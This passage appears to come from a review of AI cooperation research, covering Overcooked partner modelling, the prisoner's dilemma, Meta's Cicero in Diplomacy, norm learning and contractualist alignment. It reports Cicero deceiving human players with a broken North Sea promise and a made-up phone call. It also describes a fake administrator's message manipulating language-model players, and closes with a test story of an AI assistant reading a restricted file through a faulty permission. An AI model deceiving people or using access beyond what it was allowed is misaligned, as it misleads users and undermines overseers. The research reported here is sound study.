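The agent also uses this calculation to decide when to interrupt itself. Before updating its belief, it multiplies together the probabilities of the partner's recent moves, up to ten of them, assuming the partner is using the skill the agent currently thinks most likely. If the product is below 0.04, the moves contradict the belief. Suppose the agent thinks its partner is chopping, and the partner makes three moves towards the sink, each with a probability of 0.3 for someone who is chopping. The product is 0.027, so the moves contradict the belief. If the agent updated first, its belief might already have changed to washing up, which would explain the moves, and the agent would find no contradiction.

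One odd move may mean nothing, so the agent drops its current skill only if four more conditions hold:

- Its best guess about the partner has stayed the same for three updates.
- That guess had a probability of at least 0.65.
- The agent is in the middle of a skill.
- At least six steps have passed since it last interrupted itself.

The language model then uses the updated belief to choose a new skill. A weakness of the rule is that the threshold stays the same no matter how many moves' probabilities the agent multiplies together. The product for ten ordinary moves with a probability of 0.7 each is about 0.028, so a partner who is behaving as the agent expects could trigger the rule.

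Goel and colleagues tested the agent in a burrito-making version of Overcooked, with three kitchens and twelve partners trained by reinforcement learning to like or avoid certain jobs, such as plating, chopping or fetching rice. They compared it with ProAgent, a language-model planner that doesn't stop a skill just because its partner has switched to something else. Their main measure, the belief-action gap, covers the decisions where the agent had correctly identified its partner's skill. It is the share of those decisions where the agent still chose or continued a job that didn't fit with that skill.

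| Kitchen | Partner's skill predicted correctly: BayesBeliefAgent | ProAgent | Belief-action gap: BayesBeliefAgent | ProAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 79% | 78% | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Ring-shaped | 71% | 71% | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Divided, so that each cook needs the other | 61% | 60% | 0.42 | 0.47 |

In the open kitchen, the gap halved even though the agents predicted their partners about as well as before, so the improvement came from acting on the predictions sooner. The agent also duplicated its partner's job 15 per cent of the time, compared with 30.

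An agent could also keep up with its partner by replanning all the time. Goel and colleagues tried three simpler triggers with the same planner and the same belief. These are the results for the open kitchen, with partners whose preferences concerned plating and washing:

| When the agent replans | Replans per episode | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| When the partner contradicts its belief | 2 | 1,533 |
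| On a fixed schedule | 43 | 1,490 |
| When a second language model advises it | 119 | 1,480 |
| When the partner finishes a skill or holds a relevant item | 169 | 1,510 |

The scores are too close to tell apart, since BayesBeliefAgent's score had a standard deviation of 410. The rule does save calls to the language model, which take time and cost money, but it can be too cautious about replanning. With partners whose preferences concerned chopping and cooking rice, the fixed schedule scored 515 with 15 replans, while BayesBeliefAgent scored 337 with about 2.

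Using the belief to trigger replanning helped more than describing it in the language model's prompt. In the first of those settings, an agent that did neither scored 1,080. Adding the belief to the prompt raised the score to 1,190, while using it only to trigger replanning raised it to 1,405. The pattern was weaker in the ring-shaped kitchen, where in one case the agent that did neither scored highest.

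### Training with many different partners

The main alternative is to train the agent with such varied partners that any new partner resembles one it has already trained with. Agents that train only with copies of themselves develop rigid habits, as Carroll and colleagues found in the game Overcooked. Developers therefore create a population of partners and train the agent with all of them. One method, Maximum Entropy Population, rewards the population for varied behaviour. Another, GAMMA, learns a model of how recorded partners play and uses it to generate new partners.

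In later work, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trains agents in different surroundings as well as with different partners, and *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trains them with partners that play imperfectly in varied ways. The second method improved scores and reduced collisions when its agents played with real people in five Overcooked kitchens. Scores with people were still generally lower than with other AI agents, which the researchers attribute to differences in the people's experience with the game.

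Goel and colleagues also tested GAMMA and a newer agent of this type, TALENTS, so their experiment compares the two approaches directly. The better of these two scored higher than BayesBeliefAgent in seven of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group, although one of the seven was nearly a tie. In the ring-shaped kitchen with the cooking partners, TALENTS scored 935 and BayesBeliefAgent scored 285. BayesBeliefAgent won clearly only with two of the three groups in the open kitchen. In the divided kitchen, no agent that used a language model scored more than 45.

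TALENTS also models its partners, so this result is not evidence against doing so. It sorts recorded play into several types of partner, and during a game it compares the partner's moves with what each type would do. Unlike BayesBeliefAgent, it learned its types from data and learned to choose jobs by practising the same game. Goel and colleagues attribute much of BayesBeliefAgent's shortfall to the language model's choice of jobs. A moderately better model was not enough to fix this, since replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 raised the score in four settings and lowered it in four.

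Training with varied partners is better when the task stays the same and a developer can simulate it without much computing power, as with a warehouse whose layout rarely changes. An explicit model is better when the recipe or the room changes often, because the agent can start work once somebody has described the sub-tasks. Wang and colleagues couldn't get standard reinforcement learning to complete their recipes at all with the computing power they had. An explicit model is also easier to inspect after a collision.

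A trained agent may fail with a partner unlike any in its training population. BayesBeliefAgent uses a handwritten list of skills, so if a partner does something that isn't on the list, the agent will mistake it for something that is. It was also tested only with simulated partners, so it is unclear how well its rule for interruptions would work with a person who wanders about the kitchen while thinking. TALENTS chooses from the same 27 skills, so an engineer could add the interruption rule to it, but Goel and colleagues did not test that combination.

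## Cooperating when interests differ

Traders and flatmates sometimes have a reason to cheat each other because each has a separate payoff, unlike cooks who share one score. An agent that acts for a trader or flatmate has to decide when cooperation is worth the risk of being cheated.

The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, presents it as an illegal drug deal. A buyer and a seller have agreed on a price but can't meet, so the buyer promises to leave the money in one litter bin while the seller leaves the drugs in another, far away. Each can keep the promise (cooperate) or leave nothing (defect). The buyer's payoff comes first in each cell:

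| | Seller cooperates | Seller defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Buyer defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the seller cooperates, the buyer gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the seller defects, the buyer gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. The buyer therefore does better by defecting whatever the seller does, and the same holds for the seller. Two rational players both defect and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by keeping their promises. A more accurate model of the other player would not help, because neither has misunderstood anything.

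### What repetition changes

If the two expect to trade again, defecting can lose them each other's future cooperation. Suppose each cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later deal, and each deal is followed by another with probability δ. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ), while defecting now is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more.

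But if both always defect, neither can gain by being the only one to cooperate, so that is an equilibrium too. Other equilibria favor one player. Suppose the seller cheats in every third deal, and either player will stop cooperating for good if the other departs from this pattern. The buyer averages 2.33 per deal and the seller 3.33. The buyer still does better than the 2 from mutual defection, so accepts this pattern if δ is high enough. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem: if the players care enough about the future, almost any pattern that gives each of them more than they could secure alone can be an equilibrium. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible, but the players may still settle into a different equilibrium.

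Dealing with each other repeatedly may not keep two players honest if both know which deal is the last. Neither has a reason to be honest in that deal. How they act in the deal before it then can't affect what happens in the last one, so neither has a reason to be honest there either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier deal, back to the first.

Choosing among equilibria is hard even when the players want the same one. In a game called Hi-Lo, two players get 6 each if both choose H, 3 each if both choose L, and nothing if their choices differ. H is the better choice for each player only if they expect the other to choose it, and Colman argues that the standard assumptions of game theory give neither player a reason to choose H. Two agents from different developers can have this problem in a repeated dilemma. If one expects to take turns and the other expects equal shares in every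 round, each will treat the other's moves as cheating. A norm can settle which equilibrium they play.

### People cooperate more than the theory predicts

In the largest prisoner's dilemma experiment that Colman reviews, people cooperated in almost half of their choices. When they knew how many rounds they would play, they often still cooperated more than 30 per cent of the time, and a sizeable minority cooperated in the last round. An agent that predicted people's choices from standard game theory would expect them to defect, so it would defect too and lose the gains from cooperation. Colman proposes "psychological game theory", which replaces some of the standard assumptions about how players reason.

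A defender of rational choice can reply that the table leaves out part of what people care about. In a model by the economist Matthew Rabin, a player's payoff rises by a fraction w of the other's payoff if the other acts kindly, and falls by the same fraction if the other acts meanly. If w is 0.5 and the seller cooperates, the buyer gets 4.5 by either cooperating (3 + 1.5) or cheating (4 + 0.5). If w is any higher, the buyer does better to cooperate with a seller who cooperates, but still does better to cheat a seller who cheats. The dilemma has then become a coordination game, in which the buyer's best choice depends on how likely the buyer thinks the seller is to cooperate. If w is 0.75, the buyer should cooperate only if that probability is above 83 per cent.

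Colman answers that changed payoffs can't explain everything. If each player in Hi-Lo also counts the other's payoff, the 6 becomes 12 and the 3 becomes 6, so the puzzle remains. Players who ask what is best for the team choose H at once, and they also cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In another proposal, Stackelberg reasoning, each player chooses as if the other will foresee the choice and respond in their own best interest. This also leads to H, but to defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Colman and a colleague had 100 people play twelve simple games. In the nine where Stackelberg reasoning makes a definite prediction, including the prisoner's dilemma, between 78 and 98 per cent chose as predicted. People's willingness to cooperate evidently varies a lot with the setting, so a fixed estimate of it would be a poor human model.

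### An agent that cooperates with its own kind

An agent can instead estimate how cooperative each partner is, and care about that partner's payoff accordingly. In 2025 Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, presented such an agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator. An earlier version appeared in Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 thesis. The agent i chooses the action with the highest utility

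Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ × Rⱼ

where Rᵢ is its own payoff, Rⱼ is the payoff of another player j, and bᵢⱼ is its belief that j is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. If it is certain of this, it values j's payoff as much as its own. If it is certain of the opposite, it ignores j's payoff.

Suppose Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator who can give up 1 point to give Alice 3. His utility from giving is −1 + 3b, where b is the probability he assigns to Alice being a Bayesian Reciprocator too, so he gives if b is above one third. He starts with a belief of 0.5 that Alice is like him, 0.25 that she is selfish and cares only about her own payoff, and 0.25 that she is altruistic and values everybody's payoff equally. Giving therefore has a utility of 0.5, so he would give.

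Now suppose Alice has the first turn and refuses to give. A selfish player would refuse on purpose, while the other two types would do so only by accident. If players do the opposite of what they intend 5 per cent of the time, Bob's belief that Alice is like him becomes

0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95) = 0.09

This is below one third, so Bob refuses in turn. (Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues divide the error rate by the number of available actions, which would make the figure 0.05.) The same refusal can mean something quite different if Bob has just refused Alice:

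| What Bob has seen | Alice is like Bob | Alice is altruistic | Alice is selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Alice refuses | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Alice gives | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Alice refuses after Bob refused her | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Alice gives after Bob refused her | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.05 |

The agent also becomes more forgiving as evidence accumulates. If Alice refuses in the first round and gives in the second, Bob's belief returns to 0.50. If she gives three times and then refuses once, his belief stays at about 0.67, because an accident is now by far the most likely explanation for the refusal.

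### Avoiding endless recursion

To interpret Alice's refusal, Bob needs to know what she believed about him. That depends on what she thought he believed about her, and so on without end. Many models stop at a fixed depth, as the level-k waiters did. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues instead have Bob assume that Alice's belief about him is the one an outsider would form after seeing exactly what Bob and Alice have both seen. Alice makes the same assumption about Bob's belief, so neither has to work through further layers of belief.

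Suppose Bob refuses by accident. He knows he meant to give, but an outsider wouldn't know that, so he expects Alice to be suspicious. When she refuses in return, he takes this as a sign that she may be like him, as in the fourth row of the table, and gives on his next turn. That brings her belief about him back to 0.50, and they cooperate again. Two players who each copied the other's last move would keep refusing until another accident.

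The agent needs to store one shared belief for each group of players who have seen the same events. If everyone sees everything, there is only one such group. In the worst case, every possible subset has seen something different, so ten players can form up to 1,024 groups.

### How it did in simulations

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent in populations of ten selfish players, altruists and Bayesian Reciprocators. The games varied from round to round. In each game, one player could choose from a random set of gifts or do nothing. The recipient always gained more from a gift than the giver lost. After the games, a randomly chosen player switched to the type of another player, most often a high scorer. The researchers calculated how common each type would be in the long run.

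Selfish players were the most common type when each pair played fewer than three rounds, and Bayesian Reciprocators were the most common when pairs played three or more. With nine rounds per pair, Bayesian Reciprocators outcompeted selfish players as long as actions went wrong less than 30 per cent of the time. They also succeeded when no two players met twice, provided enough of the games were public, because an agent could learn about a partner by watching how that partner treated others.

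Mistakes in what players saw did much more damage. In the public games, selfish players took over once the rate of such mistakes reached 7.5 per cent. If Bob sees a gift where everyone else saw a refusal, the shortcut leads him to assume that they saw a gift too, so he misjudges their beliefs and then misreads their actions. A household robot that used the shortcut would have the same problem if its camera were imperfect.

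In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agent competed with fixed strategies in populations of 100. These are some of the best known:

| Strategy | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | If the partner cooperated last time |
| Generous tit-for-tat | As tit-for-tat, and 66% of the time after the partner defected |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | If both players made the same choice last time |
| Forgiver | Unless it cooperated last time and the partner defected |
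| Always defect | Never |

Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, cooperation survived only in long games with few errors. In those games, win-stay, lose-shift was the most common strategy when players moved at the same time, and Forgiver was the most common when they took turns. Always defect won in nearly all other settings. With the Bayesian Reciprocator added, it became the most common type in both the simultaneous and turn-taking games in nearly all settings tested, with no change to its design. The cooperative fixed strategies collapsed when errors exceeded 10 per cent, while the Bayesian Reciprocator tolerated two to three times that rate. Always defect still won when games were very short or errors very frequent.

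### What the simulations leave open

The agent began every simulation with a list of the types of player it might meet. That list doesn't include a swindler who gives while the stakes are small and refuses when they are large. After a run of small gifts, the agent would treat the swindler's first large refusal as an accident. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that a player can't fake being a Bayesian Reciprocator without behaving like one. That is true over a whole game, but a swindler only has to behave like one until it can gain more by refusing. The researchers suggest that later versions of the agent could discover new types for themselves.

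More troublingly, the agent cares only about its own kind. In the last row of the table, Alice gives even though Bob has just refused her. Bob concludes that she is probably an altruist, his belief that she is like him falls to 0.09, and he stops giving to her. People often restart a friendship by forgiving first, and this agent would take advantage of them. A designer could extend its concern to altruists, but that would create a new type, which might not spread as well.

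No people took part, and all the players knew what each gift was worth to everyone. With a human partner, the agent would also have to infer how much that person valued each gift, and it could mistake an unusual preference for selfishness.

### Cicero and negotiation with people

Cicero, an agent that Meta built for the board game Diplomacy, had to cooperate with people who could lie to it. In the game, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Before each turn they negotiate in private, two at a time, and then all submit their orders at once. A player's army can support another player's attack, so everyone needs allies, but nothing forces anyone to keep a promise.

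Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain why Cicero could not simply learn by playing against copies of itself. As in Overcooked, agents trained that way did badly with people, because they did not play as human allies expected. Cicero instead works in four steps, which it repeats whenever it sends or receives a message:

1. A model trained on human games predicts each player's move from the board and the conversation. The planning method piKL then shifts these predictions towards moves that would benefit that player.
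2. Cicero chooses the move that does best against the predictions, with a slight preference for moves that fit what it has said.
3. For each message it picks an intent, which consists of its own planned move and a move for the recipient. It chooses the recipient's move that helps Cicero most, among those the recipient is likely to make.
4. A language model writes a message to match the intent. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would weaken Cicero's position.

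In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85 per cent chance that England will withdraw, and pulls back its own fleet. If England sends a hostile reply, Cicero predicts an attack, so it attacks England with its fleet and defends the coast with its armies. If England agrees only on condition that France leaves two key positions, Cicero keeps them, because giving them up would make it too vulnerable. The messages change Cicero's beliefs about England, but it still checks each proposal against its own interests.

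Tying messages to intents made them more reliable. Experts judged 93 per cent of Cicero's unfiltered messages to be consistent with its plan, compared with 76 per cent for a language model that saw neither the intents nor the board.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who were not told they were facing an AI. It averaged 25.8 per cent of the available points, while its opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game, and it won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. The games allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, which may have helped hide its mistakes.

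### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disagreed in *AI Deception* after going through its game records. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England through the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend it there, and once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany. In another game, Cicero broke down for ten minutes and explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Andrew Goff, one of Cicero's developers, wrote on the team's behalf in an online discussion, through the account MetaAI_Official, that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident.

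Cicero's design explains much of the disagreement. It bases each message on the move it plans at that moment, but when the plan changes, almost nothing makes it act on what it said before. Its statements about later turns come from a model that imitates people, who often lie in this game, rather than from its plan. The filters also miss about a third of the messages that contradict an intent. Park and colleagues reply that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, since Cicero made its promise to England after planning the attack. They are right that England was deceived, whatever the cause, but they selected individual examples, which can't show how often this happened.

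Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured it in 24 new games. Two to four people played in each, and Cicero took the remaining places. This time the players knew an AI was present.

| | Messages from Cicero to people | Messages between people |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a commitment | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Recipient suspected a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Attempts at persuasion that worked | 10.9% | 21.1% |

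Cicero broke commitments about half as often as human players did, yet they suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. The rates of broken commitments in the first row are rough, because about half of the cases the researchers' software flagged were false alarms, and the software could not detect a betrayed alliance unless the players had named specific moves.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of it filled 99 of the 168 player places, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Its strength came mostly from tactics. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that count towards winning), and the true effect may have been zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

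People marked about 5 per cent of their messages to Cicero as lies, but only about 2 per cent of those to one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to Cicero more because they thought it would not hold a grudge. Bakhtin and colleagues had acknowledged that Cicero did not consider how its messages would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Repeated interaction supports cooperation only if players expect their behaviour to have consequences later, and Cicero gave people little reason to expect any. An engineer who wants an agent to keep its promises, and others to keep theirs, should therefore build into its objective both a penalty for breaking promises and a memory of who has broken them.

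### Language models in the same game

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) still lists Cicero as an example of premeditated deception. Researchers have since moved from building specialized players to using general language models. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes one for Diplomacy. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had language models play the full game without special training or a planner. The models played from a program's written description of the board, which included the nearest enemies and the legal moves.

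Even fairly small models could finish a game, but between 6 and 14 per cent of the orders in the main test were invalid. The models were also too passive. Mistral-Small left its units where they were in 59 per cent of its orders, and more aggressive instructions reduced this to 24 per cent. Those instructions also raised the wins of another small model, Devstral-Small, from three games in ten to nine. Because a change of wording can make a model look like a much better or worse strategist, any single comparison with a planning agent is hard to trust.

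The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2 when the players could not send messages, but only 0.65 more when they could. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 became reluctant to take territory from its allies. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because with 20 games per model, the 0.65-point difference could easily be chance.

They also tested how easily messages could change a model's attitude toward another player. Turkey had one round of messages to win over the other players, who were all run by Mistral-Small and all began as its enemies. Apologies and lies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command succeeded about as often as the best of these and shifted attitudes more than twice as far. An agent that also calculated what Turkey stood to gain would have had some protection against this.

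Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used the part of Cicero that estimates how good a position is to do such a calculation. When one player proposes a joint move to another, their method computes three quantities:

- Bait: how much the recipient would gain by agreeing, if the sender keeps the promise
- Switch: how much the recipient would lose if they agree and the sender breaks it
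- Edge: how much the sender would gain from the recipient's agreement while following a different plan

A small neural network combines these numbers with the text of the message. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages between people, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. Of the messages the network flagged as deceptive, 95 per cent were lies. The researchers also used the language model Llama 3.1 to judge messages, giving it the board and the orders that Cicero predicted for the sender. It labelled nearly half of the messages deceptive, so most of those labels must have been wrong.

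Llama made poor use of the game solver's prediction in its prompt, while a much simpler network did better when given the solver's estimates as numbers. The network had also trained on labelled lies from the same game, which probably explains part of its advantage. A detector that rarely flags an honest message may still miss many lies, so a negotiating agent should not assume a message is honest just because the detector did not flag it.

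## Learning social norms and reaching agreements

The Bayesian Reciprocator kept a separate belief about each player, which works for a few partners but not for a crowd. Suppose thirty people share a garden and each could have any of ten goals, so that their goals can combine in 10³⁰ ways. An agent that treats the thirty as independent needs only 300 probabilities, but people respond to one another. If the agent also tracks what each person thinks each of the others wants, it must update another 870 beliefs.

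A shared rule removes much of the need to infer each person's goals. If nobody in the garden picks fruit from a neighbour's plot, the agent can predict that a stranger will walk past the neighbour's apples, whatever the stranger came for. It can also learn the rule quickly, because everybody's behaviour is evidence about it. Zhi-Xuan plans to combine the two approaches in software that models users and teammates in detail, models crowds coarsely, and represents the norms and institutional roles that people share.

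### Treating rules as hypotheses

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, infer norms in much the same way as an assistant infers a goal. They define a norm-augmented Markov game, in which each agent has its own reward and a belief about which norms the group follows. A norm is a function ν that reads an agent's history h and returns 1 if the agent has broken the rule and 0 if it hasn't. The agent maximises

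R′ = R − Σ P(ν) × C(ν) × ν(h)

where R is its own reward, P(ν) is its belief that the norm holds, and C(ν) is what it loses by breaking the norm. The designer builds this cost into the agent, so the agent has a reason to comply even if nobody would punish it.

The candidate norms are either prohibitions or obligations. A prohibition specifies an action and a forbidden effect, such as moving onto a square with apples in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when more than 30 per cent of the river is dirty, an agent in the role of cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. The agent normally plans for its own reward while avoiding prohibited actions. When something triggers an obligation, the agent switches to planning for the obligation's goal.

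The learner assumes that all the other agents know the norms and mostly follow them. This assumption is false if some of them are newcomers too, but it means the learner doesn't have to work out what each agent believes about the norms. The experiments used 68 candidate norms, which can form about 3 × 10²⁰ different sets. To avoid considering every set, the learner updates its belief in each norm separately, as if that norm were the only one.

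Take a prohibition on picking a neighbour's fruit, with a prior probability of 0.05. The learner expects people to pass up the fruit with probability 0.95 if the prohibition holds and 0.5 if it doesn't. After n people have passed it up, Bayes' rule gives

P(rule) = 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ / (0.05 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.95 × 0.5ⁿ)

| What the learner has seen | Belief in the rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.05 |
| Five people pass up the fruit | 0.57 |
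| Ten people pass it up | 0.97 |
| An eleventh person picks some | 0.76 |
| Three more people pass it up | 0.96 |

One violation lowers the learner's belief in the norm by more than three refusals can restore, because the norm makes picking fruit ten times less likely but makes passing it up only 1.9 times more likely. In the main experiment, the learner followed a norm once its belief reached 0.95, which happens at the tenth refusal in this example. The real system gets its probabilities from a planner and the Boltzmann formula, with a penalty for each violation.

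### Newcomers, generations and new groups

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a simulated world where agents eat apples. The apples grow back faster when more apples are around them, and more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Colours mark each agent's territory and role, but nothing physically stops an agent from taking another's apples. The experienced agents practised five norms on matters such as leaving apples to regrow, respecting territory, cleaning the river and paying the cleaner.

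After watching three experienced agents for 300 steps, a newcomer had learned 83 per cent of their norms, but only 32 per cent of the norms it had learned were real (roughly four real rules and nine false ones). That share had been 47 per cent after 75 steps. More observation helped the newcomer find real norms but also added false ones. It had most trouble with the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that there was no such duty.

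With all five norms in force, the group's total reward kept rising and most of the orchards survived, while without the norms the orchards quickly dried up.

In another experiment, older agents "died" and newcomers replaced them. The prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the group forgot its obligations even when agents lived for 600. An agent could learn the duties of its role only from others in the same role. These agents also chose again every 10 steps which norms to follow, favouring the ones they believed in more, so they often abandoned a duty halfway through.

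Three learners with no experienced agents to copy also came to agree on norms. Each tried out norms at random in the same way, and at first they believed in different ones. But whenever one agent happened to follow a norm, the others saw evidence for it, and gradually all three came to believe in some of the same norms. Many of these were useless, such as not moving while facing east.

### How much less data it needs

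The claim that explicit models need six to seven orders of magnitude less experience than model-free learning is hard to reproduce from this paper. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan compare their 300 steps with the "millions of steps" that model-free agents needed in earlier published work. Three million steps would be 10,000 times as many, or four orders of magnitude. Six orders would require 300 million steps. In the thesis, Zhi-Xuan claims only "orders of magnitude less data".

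The comparison is also uneven, because nobody tested the two kinds of agent in the same environment. The Bayesian learner started with a reasonably accurate model of its environment and a list of candidate norms that included every correct one. A model-free agent has to learn both how to act and which actions the group allows. The Bayesian learner probably needs far less experience, but part of its advantage comes from what the engineer gave it, and it needs more computing time for each decision.

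Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested model-free agents and language models in one environment. A newcomer enters a café, shop or similar place where six to ten agents follow a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as queueing in a zigzag. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red cross that everybody can see. After 200 steps of learning, the newcomer has to complete a task in a new situation without a single violation:

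| Newcomer | Success in the layout where it learned |
|---|---|
| Model-free agents, after a million steps per norm | 8–13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 91% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88% |

The human figure overstates typical human performance, since it uses only the best participant for each norm. Language models clearly learn norms from much less experience than model-free agents do. GPT-5.6 Sol could mostly follow a norm when told what it was, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm.

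The models learned mainly from their own punishments and hardly at all from watching others comply, the evidence the Bayesian learner relies on. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without punishment, but revised its belief only when it received a red cross itself. With the numbers in the fruit example, two violations would have cut a Bayesian learner's belief from 0.97 to 0.24. But Li and colleagues didn't test a Bayesian rule learner, so it is unclear how one would score.

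### Habits, bad rules and divided groups

Some of the newcomer's false norms in the apple world came from mistaking a regularity for a rule. It concluded, for example, that nobody may move when more than 55 per cent of the river is dirty. Nobody had ever moved in those conditions, but only because the cleaner never let the river get that dirty.

The fruit example has the same weakness. Suppose the apples are sour, and people refuse them 95 per cent of the time even without a rule. Ten refusals would then be little evidence of a prohibition, but a learner that expects people to want the apples half the time would still put the probability of a prohibition at 0.97. An agent can tell a rule from a preference only if it has a good model of what people would do without the rule.

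Seeing how people react to violations would also help an agent learn norms. If someone picks the fruit and nobody minds, there is probably no rule against it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left punishment out of their experiments, though their framework allows for it.

Language models can confuse habits with rules even when they can see what gets punished. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a small model join a group of AI agents that were answering exam questions together. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden norm, such as including a particular symbol. Some members also had personal habits that nobody enforced. A separate module inferred the norm and edited the newcomer's messages. Of the modules tested, those that followed the norm best also copied the most habits. Modules that took refusals into account copied habits somewhat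 less, but still failed to separate them from norms.

Wynn and colleagues then gave copying a downside by limiting messages to 200 words and giving members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Young children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside. The language models went on copying, and both their answers and their compliance with the real norm got much worse. In *NormGym*, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook an added habit for the norm. That test covered only the eight norms the model had already learned perfectly, and its sanctions showed directly who had broken the rule.

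A learner can also correctly learn a harmful norm. In a workplace where nobody reports safety faults, it could correctly infer that people expect silence. By keeping quiet, it would give the next newcomer more evidence for the norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that a built-in penalty for violations can help keep harmful norms in place, and they expect better norms to emerge if agents are more strategic about which ones they follow.

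The assumption that everyone shares the same norms fails when a community is divided. Suppose half the people in the garden follow the fruit rule and the other half don't. The learner watches 20 people from each half, and 19 of the first group and 10 of the second don't pick any fruit. If it pools all 40 observations, its belief in the rule falls below 0.01 per cent, and it may pick fruit in front of people who forbid it. If it judges the first group separately, its belief is 99.9 per cent. An engineer can include group membership in the candidate rules, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did with roles, but this works only if the learner can tell who belongs to which group.

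### Working out what people would agree to

An agent that learns norms knows what a group expects, but not whether a rule deserves to be followed or what to do when no rule fits. In contractualism, a family of moral theories, an action's rightness depends on whether the people it affects would agree to it under suitable conditions. Contractualism appeals to researchers who reject individual preferences as the target for AI, because it starts from standards that people with different values could share.

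Levine, Chater and colleagues use the idea in *Resource-rational contractualism* to explain how people make moral judgements. They often model the ideal agreement with the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over having no agreement. Suppose two people are dividing ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would never agree to it. The product is largest when each person gets five tokens, worth $5 to the first and $10 to the second.

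People can't negotiate before every decision, so they use substitutes that take less effort. They may use virtual bargaining, which means simulating the negotiation in their heads. If you are hungry and a colleague keeps snack bars in her desk, you can ask yourself whether she would let you take one. Or people may follow a rule based on past agreements, such as not taking other people's food. A rule is less accurate in unusual cases but takes almost no effort.

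In one experiment, participants judged whether it was acceptable for someone to paint a neighbour's house blue in return for a large sum of money when the neighbour couldn't be contacted. They tended to find it acceptable if the neighbour got a big enough share. A rule against damaging property would forbid it whatever the share, and a theory based only on total benefit would ignore how the money was divided. Virtual bargaining predicted the judgements best. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have since worked towards a probabilistic model of such judgements in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*.

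Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems choose between these methods too. The agent picks the method m that maximises

E[ product of everyone's gains from the arrangement that m finds − cost of using m ]

Suppose a rule would give an expected product of 6 at a cost of 0.1, and a simulated negotiation would give 7 at a cost of 2. The agent should follow the rule, for a net 5.9 instead of 5. If the products were ten times as large, it should simulate the negotiation, for a net 68 instead of 59.9.

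However, subtracting a cost from a product is awkward because the result depends on the units. If an engineer switches from dollars to cents, the product of two people's gains becomes 10,000 times larger, but the cost becomes only 100 times larger. The agent might then switch from rules to simulation even though nothing has changed except the units.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea by prompting four language models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, with 240 stories about AI agents. Following the rule was the right answer in the 120 easy stories, while breaking it would benefit everyone in the 120 hard ones. In one hard story, an AI research assistant needs a figure from a restricted file to win a $1 million grant. The file's owner is unreachable, but a faulty permission setting lets the assistant read the file.

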